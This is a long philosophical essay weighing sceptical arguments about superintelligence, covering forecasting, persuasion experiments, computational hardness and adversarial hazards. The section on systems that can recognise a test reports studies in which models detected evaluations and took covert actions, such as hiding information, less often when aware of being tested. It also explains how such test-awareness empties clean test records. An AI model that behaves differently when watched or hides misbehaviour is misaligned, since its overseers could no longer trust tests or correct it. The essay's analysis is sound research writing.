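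In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", combining superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few people would ever make. They reject the usual picture, in which AI begins with narrow skills, reaches the human level and then continues to superintelligence. Like Kelly, they think any single scale of intelligence is arbitrary, but they draw a more practical conclusion about how to interpret failures.

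Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can make a program mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people can't see the difference. Critics have taken such errors as proof that these programs only imitate understanding. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggesting that the programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People also fall for optical illusions. Those mistakes might look ridiculous to a being that doesn't make them, but nobody concludes from them that people lack general intelligence.

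A single bizarre failure doesn't show that a system is unintelligent, nor does a high score on an IQ test show that it is intelligent in general. But if a system fails at most tasks of a certain kind, people have good reason to think it lacks the ability. And a driverless car that mistakes a lorry for the sky is dangerous even if its error is no stranger than an optical illusion.

The factor studies find that abilities are strongly correlated among AI models, but a strong general factor is compatible with a very strange pattern of abilities. The studies therefore need not contradict Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who say that a single scale loses a great deal of information when abilities are only weakly correlated. Suppose three models score 20, 60 and 100 on a reading test and 5, 15 and 25 on a clock-drawing test, while an ordinary person scores 80 on both. The two tests are perfectly correlated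 across the models, so one factor explains all the variance, yet the best model reads better than the person and draws clocks much worse.

Factor analysis misses this because it compares models only with one another. It also can't detect an ability that all the models have, or all lack, to the same degree. Epoch similarly warns that its scores for mathematics and programming depend on how hard tasks are for AI models, not for people. We can therefore learn a good deal from these studies about whether models' abilities improve together, but very little about how close models are to exceeding people in every area.

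### General or universal

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said that general intelligence doesn't exist. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to us only because we can't imagine most of the problems we can't solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

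A universal intelligence would be good at every possible problem. The no free lunch theorems make such an intelligence very unlikely, and LeCun is right that people are nowhere near universal. A general intelligence only has to cope with a wide range of problems, including many that are new to it. People who evolved as hunters and gatherers have learned to play chess and build aircraft, which is what Hassabis means by general. LeCun said that his disagreement with Hassabis was largely about vocabulary.

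Bostrom's definition doesn't require universality, because it concerns "domains of interest". LeCun's remark therefore doesn't prove that superintelligence is incoherent. A machine could be as specialised as people are, in LeCun's sense, and still outperform them at nearly everything they care about.

A 2026 paper that LeCun co-authored proposes replacing human-like generality as the goal of AI research with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to outdo people at any important task, and would also acquire useful skills that people lack. This goal differs because it emphasises learning instead of a fixed list of abilities. But a system that could learn these tasks and skills quickly would come close to meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and would hardly worry people who fear superintelligence any less.

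### Uneven, but above the human level

An Olympic decathlete may be much better at hurdles than at the shot put and still beat an ordinary person at all ten events. Similarly, an AI system with very uneven abilities could be better than people at everything, as long as its weakest ability was above the human level. Current systems are uneven, but this alone doesn't show that future ones will be worse than people at some things.

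Chilson and Schwitzgebel think some human advantages will probably last as long as AI systems are built differently from us. A different design is a good reason to expect a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Robots may struggle with crafts for a long time, for example, because good data for training robot hands is much scarcer than text. But how many of an AI system's weak points would be below the human level depends on how far all its abilities have risen.

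Bostrom's definition allows for a few such exceptions. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) draws a superintelligence as a jagged shape that exceeds the human level in 17 of 20 domains. Sotos contrasts it with a "savant", a system far better than people in only one or a few domains, such as a calculator or a program that predicts protein shapes.

A single weakness can still matter a great deal when a task needs every skill. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a system succeeds 99% of the time at each of the first nine but only 20% of the time at the last. It will complete the project about 18% of the time. Someone who tested only the first nine steps would badly overestimate how often the system finishes the project.

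But the system could use another program or ask a person for help with the last step. Sotos points out that a person working with a savant is at least as capable as a person alone in every domain, and far more capable in the savant's specialty. If a person did the last step and succeeded 95% of the time, the person and the system would together complete the ten-step project about 87% of the time.

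## Whether a complicated world leaves room for greater intelligence

Someone can accept that "superintelligence" has a definite meaning and still doubt that it matters. The description "a person who plays tic-tac-toe far better than any careful adult" is clear, but it fits nobody, because careful adults already play perfectly. Nor can anyone predict coin tosses far better than other adults, because in the long run everyone is right half the time. Heninger and Johnson point out that a task can leave little room to outperform people for either reason. People may already do it almost perfectly, or it may be so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly.

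If most of the tasks people care about were like predicting coin tosses, even an enormously intelligent machine might achieve hardly more than we do. The complication argument's conclusion, that superintelligence is no new kind of threat, would then follow without premise 3.

### Planning in a chaotic world

Heninger and Johnson argue that the limits on forecasting chaotic systems make intelligence less useful, since planners need to foresee what their plans will do. They apply the point to the human brain. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. If this makes some of a person's reactions unpredictable, even a superintelligence would find it harder to control that person precisely over the long term.

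They accept that many tasks still leave plenty of room to do better than people, and that a superintelligence might predict the statistics of chaotic systems better than we do. A sceptic who argues that chaos leaves almost nothing for greater intelligence to do is making a much stronger claim than theirs.

Many good plans don't depend on long forecasts, which is a problem for the stronger claim. A farmer who can't say when it will rain can build a reservoir. A vaccine protects a child even though nobody knows whether she would have caught the disease. Skilled pinball players try to keep the ball where their flippers can control it, rather than calculate the next twelve bounces. Chaos does little to reduce the advantage of someone who is better at finding plans that work whatever happens.

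Repeated corrections can also steer a chaotic system. In Heninger's simplified pinball machine, errors grow about fivefold with each bounce. If somebody could measure the ball's course to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce, the error would reach only about half a millimetre before the next nudge, and the ball could stay on course for as long as the nudges continued. Pilots cross turbulent air in much the same way, without forecasting each gust.

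Steering a chaotic system can take very little force, because a tiny push now can have a large effect later, but the controller has to know which way to push. A player who wanted to send the ball to a particular place twelve bounces later by nudging it one atom's width would have to know its present course to within less than an atom's width. Steering therefore requires either extraordinarily accurate knowledge or continued access to the system, and a controller who loses access soon loses control. Other people may be steering too, and if they can observe the system more often and respond faster, they may cancel out the pushes of a much cleverer rival.

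This counter-reply partly supports what Heninger and Johnson say about manipulation. A manipulator who wanted to control one person's decisions for years would probably have to stay in touch with that person. But a swindler who writes to a million people needs only a few of them to answer, and can expect roughly the usual response rate without predicting any one person's reaction.

The strong version of the argument would also have wrongly ruled out past progress. In 1700, somebody could have argued that weather, war and disease were unpredictable, that plans depend on prediction, and that later generations would therefore achieve little more than their ancestors. People have since eradicated smallpox and flown to the Moon. To rule out similar gains by a superintelligence, a sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities that anyone could use. Chaos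 theory doesn't show this, and recent doubts about the two-week limit on weather forecasts suggest that people are still finding some.

### Problems with no fast method

Adams, who would like to replace talk of intelligence with talk of hardness, expects limits for a different reason. Some problems seem to require an impossible amount of computation, however intelligent the solver is. One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start.

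With n cities, there are

(n − 1)! / 2

different routes, if we count a route and its reverse as one. For 20 cities, that is about 6 × 10¹⁶. A computer that checked a billion routes per second would take nearly two years. For 25 cities it would take about ten million years. Cleverer methods exist, but the best ones that come with a guarantee for every possible map still roughly double their work with each extra city, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more cities in the same time.

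Deciding whether there is a route shorter than a given length is NP-complete. A proposed route is quick to check by adding up the distances, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one short enough. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, but Adams writes that all serious people who study the question believe none does. He concludes that hard problems will limit an artificial superintelligence much as they limit us. He also suggests that engineers could build safeguards from such problems, as cryptographers do when they encrypt messages so that reading one without the key requires solving a hard problem.

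The independent writer Gwern had answered an argument of this kind in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Gwern lays it out roughly as follows.

1. Most of the tasks an intelligent system needs to solve are NP-hard or harder (an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete ones).
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best system will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
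4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.

Gwern considers every one of these steps questionable or false, and the travelling salesman problem illustrates why. Programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities and proved that there is no shorter one. They calculated minimum lengths for whole groups of routes, which let them rule out vast numbers at once without checking each route, until only the best was left. By 2007, researchers had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. On a trip of 1,000 kilometres, that would add less than 500 metres.

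This is consistent with the theory that no known method finds the shortest route quickly on every map. That doesn't imply that the maps people use are among the worst, or that an almost perfect route is hard to find. Some problems are harder. If the "distances" can be arbitrary numbers, so that a detour may be shorter than the direct road, even guaranteeing a route within a fixed multiple of the shortest is NP-hard. Cryptographers choose problems that seem hard in nearly every case.

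The same records also slightly support the sceptic. If a delivery company's routes are already within 0.05% of the best possible, a superintelligence could hardly shorten them. But so little room for improvement remains because the company's computers found those routes, and an unaided person would do much worse.

Hardness also doesn't determine who will win a competition. Go on an arbitrarily large board is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, so neither people nor computers can expect to play it perfectly. Computers nevertheless beat the best people on the standard board. Small advantages can add up over several games. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program of 2016. By the Elo formula, the program would have an expected score of 0.94 per game. If we ignore draws and treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would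 win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time.

The writer Ramez Naam used diminishing returns to argue against an intelligence explosion. He calculates that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only 70% as intelligent as itself (√2 is about 70% of 2). Gwern objects that the system could copy itself. It is also unclear how the team, with an intelligence of 1, built a mind of intelligence 2. By Naam's rule, this was four times as hard as building a mind of intelligence 1, so it presumably took longer.

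The rule gives a different result if we allow extra time. Suppose the team took four years. The new system works twice as fast, but building a mind of intelligence 4 is four times as hard as the team's job was, so it takes eight years. The next doubling takes sixteen. Under these assumptions, progress never explodes, but it continues past the human level. Naam's rule is an argument against superintelligence arriving suddenly, and it has little bearing on whether superintelligence would be powerful once it existed.

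Adams's proposal for safeguards has a practical weakness. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency has obtained protected information by intercepting computers in the post and bugging them, tapping cables and stealing keys. None of these methods requires solving the hard problem that protects the message. Good cryptography is still worth having because it closes one route completely, but its guarantee doesn't extend to the other routes.

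### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is the property that matters, and that most arguments about superintelligence focus on the wrong one. People today are biologically similar to their prehistoric ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another tool, in their view, so the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than such people.

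Narayanan and Kapoor are right to separate capability from power. A brilliant system with no network connection and nobody to talk to would have almost no power, while a very stupid program that controls an electrical grid could do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, and they want to use audits, monitoring and strict limits on what each system can access to stop those capabilities from turning into dangerous power.

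But comparing AI with people who have AI to help them can hide a large difference in ability. Anyone can play chess far better than Magnus Carlsen by copying a chess program's moves. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a person working with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. The pair is as strong as the program only because the person has stopped contributing. If people deferred to AI in many fields, they would keep their power only as long as the AI kept giving honest advice.

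Cegłowski's talk on his site Idle Words gives funnier examples of intelligence without power. Stephen Hawking could have understood his cat's behaviour perfectly and still failed to talk it into a carrier. Einstein was strong enough to try force, but he might well have failed too. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill large numbers of emus that were troubling farmers. The emus scattered whenever the soldiers came near, and the army gave up. Cegłowski concludes that even an AI system with a body might struggle to make people comply.

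Cegłowski's examples of Hawking's cat and the emus are fair examples of the limits of influence. They can't show that superintelligence is an incoherent concept, because they are funny only if Hawking is smarter than his cat and soldiers are smarter than emus. When he sets out the premises of Bostrom's argument, Cegłowski also allows that minds vastly smarter than ours may be possible.

The examples are a little one-sided as evidence about power. Vets and cat owners get reluctant cats into carriers every day, using food, towels and closed doors. Hawking could have asked somebody to do it for him. The emus won a campaign, but people decided what happened to most of the land around them. A cat doesn't understand arguments or promises, whereas an AI system can use both to influence people in their own language. Experiments could partly establish how much it could achieve by talking.

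### Is there a ceiling at the human level?

Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual. They expect that in many other fields, some error is unavoidable because events are partly random, and that people already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

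A small calculation shows what unavoidable error means in forecasting. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an election candidate has a 70% chance of winning, given everything that anybody could know today. Someone who says 70% has an expected score of

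0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

and no other forecast can do better. Someone who says 60% can expect 0.22. Perfect judgement improves the score by only 0.01, so two forecasters can look almost equal even when one of them is as good as possible.

That small difference could still be worth a lot. If a betting market sells a contract for 60 cents that pays a dollar when the candidate wins, someone who knows the real chance is 70% can expect a profit of about 17%. The limit also depends on what a forecaster has found out. Someone who discovers a reliable poll that nobody else has read might be able to say 95%, with an expected score below 0.05.

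AI Futures Project accepts that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. People differ greatly in ability, and the best person in a village is rarely the best in a city. In 1980, experts on forecasting might have thought that no one could forecast better than professional pundits. Researchers later identified "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting events, and then found ways to combine many forecasts into more accurate ones. Evolution did not select people for skill in forecasting tournaments, so it would be a coincidence if humans had reached the limit of accuracy.

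This reply is persuasive about where to start, but a long series of broken records doesn't prove that much room is left. Sprinters also keep breaking records, by smaller and smaller amounts. AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose a good example in forecasting, and that it may be closer to its limit than many other fields.

### The persuasion experiments

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the best human persuaders they could find. Across four experiments, they recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI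 system about something unrelated to politics.

AI persuaded people more effectively than the 56 debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of whom had been world champions. It did so even though the debaters chose the proposals, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
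|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight more hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. The coaching made no statistically clear difference to their results. The lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone, and the lead before coaching was 6.0 points by the same method. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

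AI did better largely because it wrote more and faster. It produced messages of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

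Human slowness mattered a good deal in text conversations, although Narayanan and Kapoor had written that it is irrelevant in most areas. Still, speed seems to have been AI's only advantage over the coached debaters, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that people are already near the limit in skill. An employer or a political campaign wouldn't care whether the advantage came from speed or skill, because nothing outside an experiment forces an AI system to type slowly.

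In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control conversations, AI raised average donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

None of this refutes the prediction about self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus for charity, because people often give to charity willingly. Losing part of a £1 bonus is an even weaker test. Nobody in these experiments tried to talk participants into ruining themselves, and such an experiment would be hard to run ethically. The experiments also don't show how AI would do face to face, or against friends and doctors whom people already trust. The debaters couldn't use AI to write their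 messages, so the results don't show how people with AI help would compare.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on new donations about four and a half months later. To have lasting influence over people, a system would probably have to keep talking to them, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week.

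### The forecasting tournaments

AI forecasters improved quickly during 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continually updated set of questions.

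On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Forecasters earned more points the closer they were to the right answer and the longer they stayed there. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

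The systems succeed largely because they can read so much. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes one from the company Preseen that worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question. Human forecasters could have found the same documents, but few would have had the time. If the limit on forecasting depends on what a forecaster has found out, a system like this can approach a limit that people rarely reach. The essay's author works with Preseen but compares the tournament results to exhibition matches and does not take them as proof that AI forecasts as well as humans do.

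Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, is more doubtful. Its *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems may simply be copying prediction markets. When researchers showed the older model GPT-4.5 the market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. Whatever the company's interests, the objection is serious, because the average of many forecasts usually beats most of the people who made them, so a system that copied it could do very well without insight of its own. On questions taken from markets, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.039 and the best AI system 0.059, where lower is better. But those figures date from around March 2026, before the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement.

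The Cup was also a limited test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was mainly about trained teams. The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, its questions cover only about four months, and many are not about geopolitics. AI may also be weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts Scott Alexander consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought top superforecasters were still better at these, and were preparing a test.

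Even complete parity between people and machines would be hard to interpret. Both may have reached the limit of what anyone can foresee, or improving machines may happen to be passing the human level this year. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a study which found that the prediction markets of 2010 had only 3% less error than simple statistical models for sports, and 6% less for films. There may have been little left to predict, or the markets of the time may not have been very good. If the best AI systems keep improving for several years on questions of the same difficulty, while superforecasters with simple tools don't, the limit was never at the human level. If the systems level off at about the superforecasters' accuracy, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about forecasting, though we would learn little from this about fields such as chemistry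 or programming.

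## Whether a superintelligence would be a different kind of hazard

A machine that outdid people at almost everything might still be the kind of danger people know how to handle. According to premise 4 of the complication argument, we already manage unpredictable systems with statistics, bounds, testing and repair. These methods have worked well on storms and ordinary software faults, neither of which responds to what people do about it.

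Hazards can usefully be divided by whether they respond to defences. A stochastic hazard varies by chance, whatever defences are in place, while an adversarial hazard looks for the weak points of a defence and adapts to it.

A flood is stochastic. Suppose a river rises above three metres once in 20 years on average, and above four metres once in 200. A town that raises its flood wall from three metres to four cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 5% to 0.5%, and the river cannot plan a way around the wall. The higher wall may push water over the opposite bank, but engineers can calculate that in advance.

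Suppose a house has ten windows and the owner puts shutters on nine. If a storm throws a branch at one window at random, the shutters will prevent a breakage nine times out of ten. But a burglar is adversarial. If he walks round the house, he will climb in through the tenth window, so the shutters give almost no protection against him.

An adversarial hazard doesn't need malice or even a mind. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, so doctors who rely on a single drug gradually make it useless. Many hazards are only partly adversarial. A burglar who tries one door on each street and moves on if it is locked is closer to the branch than to the man who walks round the house.

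In this section, "stochastic" describes how a hazard behaves, regardless of how well anyone understands it. Boaz Barak used the word differently in 2017, when he wrote that the weather had become stochastic and meant that people had come to understand it.

### Finding one fault in a million

Suppose a program fails on one input in every million. A tester who tries ten thousand inputs at random will find a failure with a probability of

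1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%. For a 95% chance, she would need about three million inputs.

Someone who searches intelligently may need far fewer tries to find a fault than someone who tries inputs at random. If there are a million possible inputs and each try rules out half of those that remain, twenty tries are enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. An attacker could therefore take a few minutes to find a fault that ordinary users would almost never encounter.

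This calculation assumes that each probe gives informative feedback. A lock with a six-digit combination has a million settings. If it only opens or stays shut, even a genius needs about half a million attempts on average. If it clicks whenever a digit is right, sixty attempts are always enough, and if it shows whether each guess is too high or too low, twenty are enough. Programs sometimes give such clues, for example by taking slightly longer to reject a password that is nearly correct.

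Defenders can remove many of these clues, which supports the sceptic's view, since intelligence is little help without information. But an attacker who can read the program's code may not need to probe it at all. Testers can read the code too, and good ones deliberately search for faults, but their job is harder because they have to find every serious fault, while an attacker needs only one.

### What a clean test record proves

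Testing can also provide statistical reassurance. If a system fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n clean trials, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about

3/n.

Ten thousand trials without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.03%. That rate would be excellent for a toaster, but a program that people use a million times a day could still fail up to 300 times a day.

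Under this bound, establishing very high reliability takes a very large number of trials. Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) gives the rate of fatal accidents in modern commercial aviation as about one in 16 million flights. To establish that rate from clean trials alone, airlines would need about 48 million flights in a row without a fatal accident. They achieved their record through gradual improvement, with deaths per kilometre travelled falling about a hundredfold over 50 years.

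Barak thinks AI safety is harder than aviation safety because people won't have 50 years to get it right. He also thinks AI has no single outcome to measure, comparable to whether a plane landed safely, because a system that can do many things can go wrong in many ways.

The 3/n bound also requires later use to resemble the trials. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives several cases where it didn't. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", behaved wildly in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Epic's sepsis tool did well in validation partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that comes too late to be useful in a hospital.

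In those cases the tests differed from real use by accident, but an attacker creates such a difference on purpose by choosing inputs that the testers left out. A failure rate of one in a million under random testing gives almost no protection against someone who knows which input fails.

### Systems that can recognise a test

The bound becomes much weaker if the system can tell a test from real use. This doesn't take great intelligence. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More tests of the same sort would have increased regulators' confidence in a false conclusion.

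Suppose an AI system behaves badly at a certain rate when it thinks a situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, only about a thousand of ten thousand clean trials count as evidence, so the upper limit they place on that rate is 0.3% instead of 0.03%. If it recognises every test, clean trials set no upper limit, however many are run.

Language models can already recognise many tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

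Later in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that recognising a test changed a model's behaviour. The model took covert actions, such as hiding information, less often when its written reasoning mentioned being in a test, and more often when they altered the reasoning to remove such mentions. By February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, warned that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

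None of this proves that the models were plotting to pass their tests, since a model that has read many descriptions of AI safety tests may have learned that careful behaviour usually follows such descriptions. Either way, the tests would underestimate how often the model misbehaves in real use.

Developers can make tests more realistic and monitor systems after release. In Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Barak accepts that tests for scheming will get harder as models become more aware of their situation. He wants monitoring to continue throughout training and real use, so that people can catch scheming before a model becomes good at hiding it.

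### Disasters without an adversary

The sceptic can reply that some of the worst disasters came from systems that had no goals and responded to nobody. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known case for this in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, arguing that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts affect one another in unexpected ways and are so tightly linked that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. He called such accidents normal because they result from how the system is organised, not from an unusual mistake.

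Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room made it look closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Each of these problems was manageable, but together they destroyed the reactor core.

A more violent example is Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, which Nielsen (2026) describes in *Which Future?*. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. More than a thousand people were seriously exposed to radiation, and the fallout caused deaths, though the number is still disputed. The designers had made a mistake about physics, and the bomb had no purpose of its own.

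These cases show that a system can be catastrophic without being intelligent, but not that every catastrophic system is the same kind of hazard. The operators' attention to other valves didn't cause the valve at Three Mile Island to stick, and the bomb would have exploded with the same force however far away its designers had stood. Moving people further from the test site would have protected them, but distance is much less reliable protection against something that is looking for them.

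This answer assumes only that a system responds to defences. It would hold even if the harm were reversible and the system were no cleverer than the people defending against it. But Perrow's argument also counts against premise 4. If serious accidents are normal in complicated systems, people manage such systems less well than the sceptic supposes. A superintelligence connected to power stations and banks could then cause normal accidents as well as any harm it did on purpose.

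### Human attackers

A better reply is that software has faced adversaries for decades. Criminals and spies attack banks, hospitals and governments every day, and society still functions. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the well-known computer security expert Bruce Schneier quotes his own 2018 argument that most of the security risks of intelligent machines are already here. Driverless cars, for example, share most of their risks with internet-connected cars that have human drivers. Schneier does worry about "class breaks", in which one attack works against every copy of a system at once, but these are also an old problem.

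Adversarial hazards are not new, as the sceptic says. But people can usually keep human attackers within limits, partly because the attackers are about as clever as the defenders, are limited in number and need sleep, and many are afraid of prison. A system that greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains would presumably be better at finding weaknesses than the people trying to fix them.

Whether a superintelligence would be a different kind of hazard therefore depends on whether it is more capable than those defending against it, not on whether the harm it does is irreversible. If a burglar could break into any bank every week whatever the police did, bankers would have a new kind of problem even if insurance repaid every theft.

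In standard game theory, both players know every available move and can calculate without limit. In a 2026 essay on Windows on Theory, Barak points out that a much more intelligent player could have moves its opponent didn't know about and could predict the opponent's strategy, except for any random choices.

Suppose a building has two doors and one guard, who can watch only one door at a time. A clever burglar will work out any pattern the guard follows, but if the guard tosses a coin each night to choose a door, he will stop half of all attempts, however intelligent the burglar is. Defenders can use the same idea when they schedule random inspections. The guarantee holds only if the two doors are the only ways in, because a burglar who finds an unlocked skylight will get in every time.

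Defenders can use AI too, though, and in cybersecurity Barak expects it to help them more than it helps attackers. Software companies earn money from new features, and other people often bear the cost of security faults, so companies have had too little reason to fix them. AI could make fixing faults cheap. It could also give hospitals and small businesses a security team that watches their networks day and night, which few of them can afford now.

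Barak offers Donald Knuth's typesetting program TeX as an example of software that is now nearly free of faults. Knuth stopped adding features in 1990 and has only corrected errors since. Few companies would freeze their products for 36 years, but AI might let them keep adding features while fixing old faults. Barak accepts that attackers may benefit more from AI in the short run because they may adopt it sooner.

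If he is right, a superintelligent attacker might face defenders with superintelligent help. He suggests ensuring that good actors have much more computing power than bad ones, because he assumes that intelligence increases with computing power. This plan works best against people who misuse AI. If the attacker is the defenders' own AI system, more computing power could make the problem worse.

### Repairing early errors

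Sceptics can still reply that dangerous AI won't arrive without warning. Schneier quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects machines to be merely annoying, then "really grumpy", then somewhat belligerent before they become more so. People could correct each generation before building the next. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the flash crash of 2010 as a precedent, because regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply.

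Repair very often works, but only if people notice the error, survive it, and fix it before it does too much further damage.

The flash crash met all of these conditions. Markets recovered within minutes, and regulators then had months to work out new rules. Castle Bravo met the first condition, and later designers didn't repeat the mistake, but people had already breathed in the fallout. If an error killed everyone, no one would be left to learn from it. This answer to the sceptic depends on the harm being irreversible, so it would apply equally to a bomb, an engineered virus or any other system that could do such harm the first time it failed.

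Even a known fault can take a long time to fix when thousands of organisations depend on the technology. Barak recalls that researchers knew in 1996 of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking whether data has changed. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used MD5 as late as 2020.

An error is usually easy to notice when a program crashes, and harder to notice when a system behaves differently while people are watching. If developers correct every misbehaviour they see in ordinary software, the remaining faults are hidden by chance, and wider use tends to reveal them. In a system that can recognise tests, correction may remove the bad behaviour or may only teach the system when to avoid it, and the test results would look the same. Misbehaviour would therefore give people a useful warning only if it appeared during testing. This argument assumes the system can recognise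 tests well enough to fool the people who run them.

### Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised many of these problems in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Science* published the lecture in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. In it, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular idea that people will always control a machine because only what someone put into it can come out.

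His main argument was that a fast machine could finish its task long before people understood what it was doing, even if they might eventually be able to understand all of it. He warned that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off", in which case an off switch would be of little use. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles are sound but the patient falls over because the nerves don't signal where the legs are.

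Wiener also described machines that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, they could beat their programmer, and tricks that had once defeated them stopped working. He thought generals might one day use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to practise on war games, because humanity wouldn't survive enough real nuclear wars for it to learn from. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and still destroy the country.

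Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules. He thought that believing otherwise meant either believing in magic or denying that people have free will.

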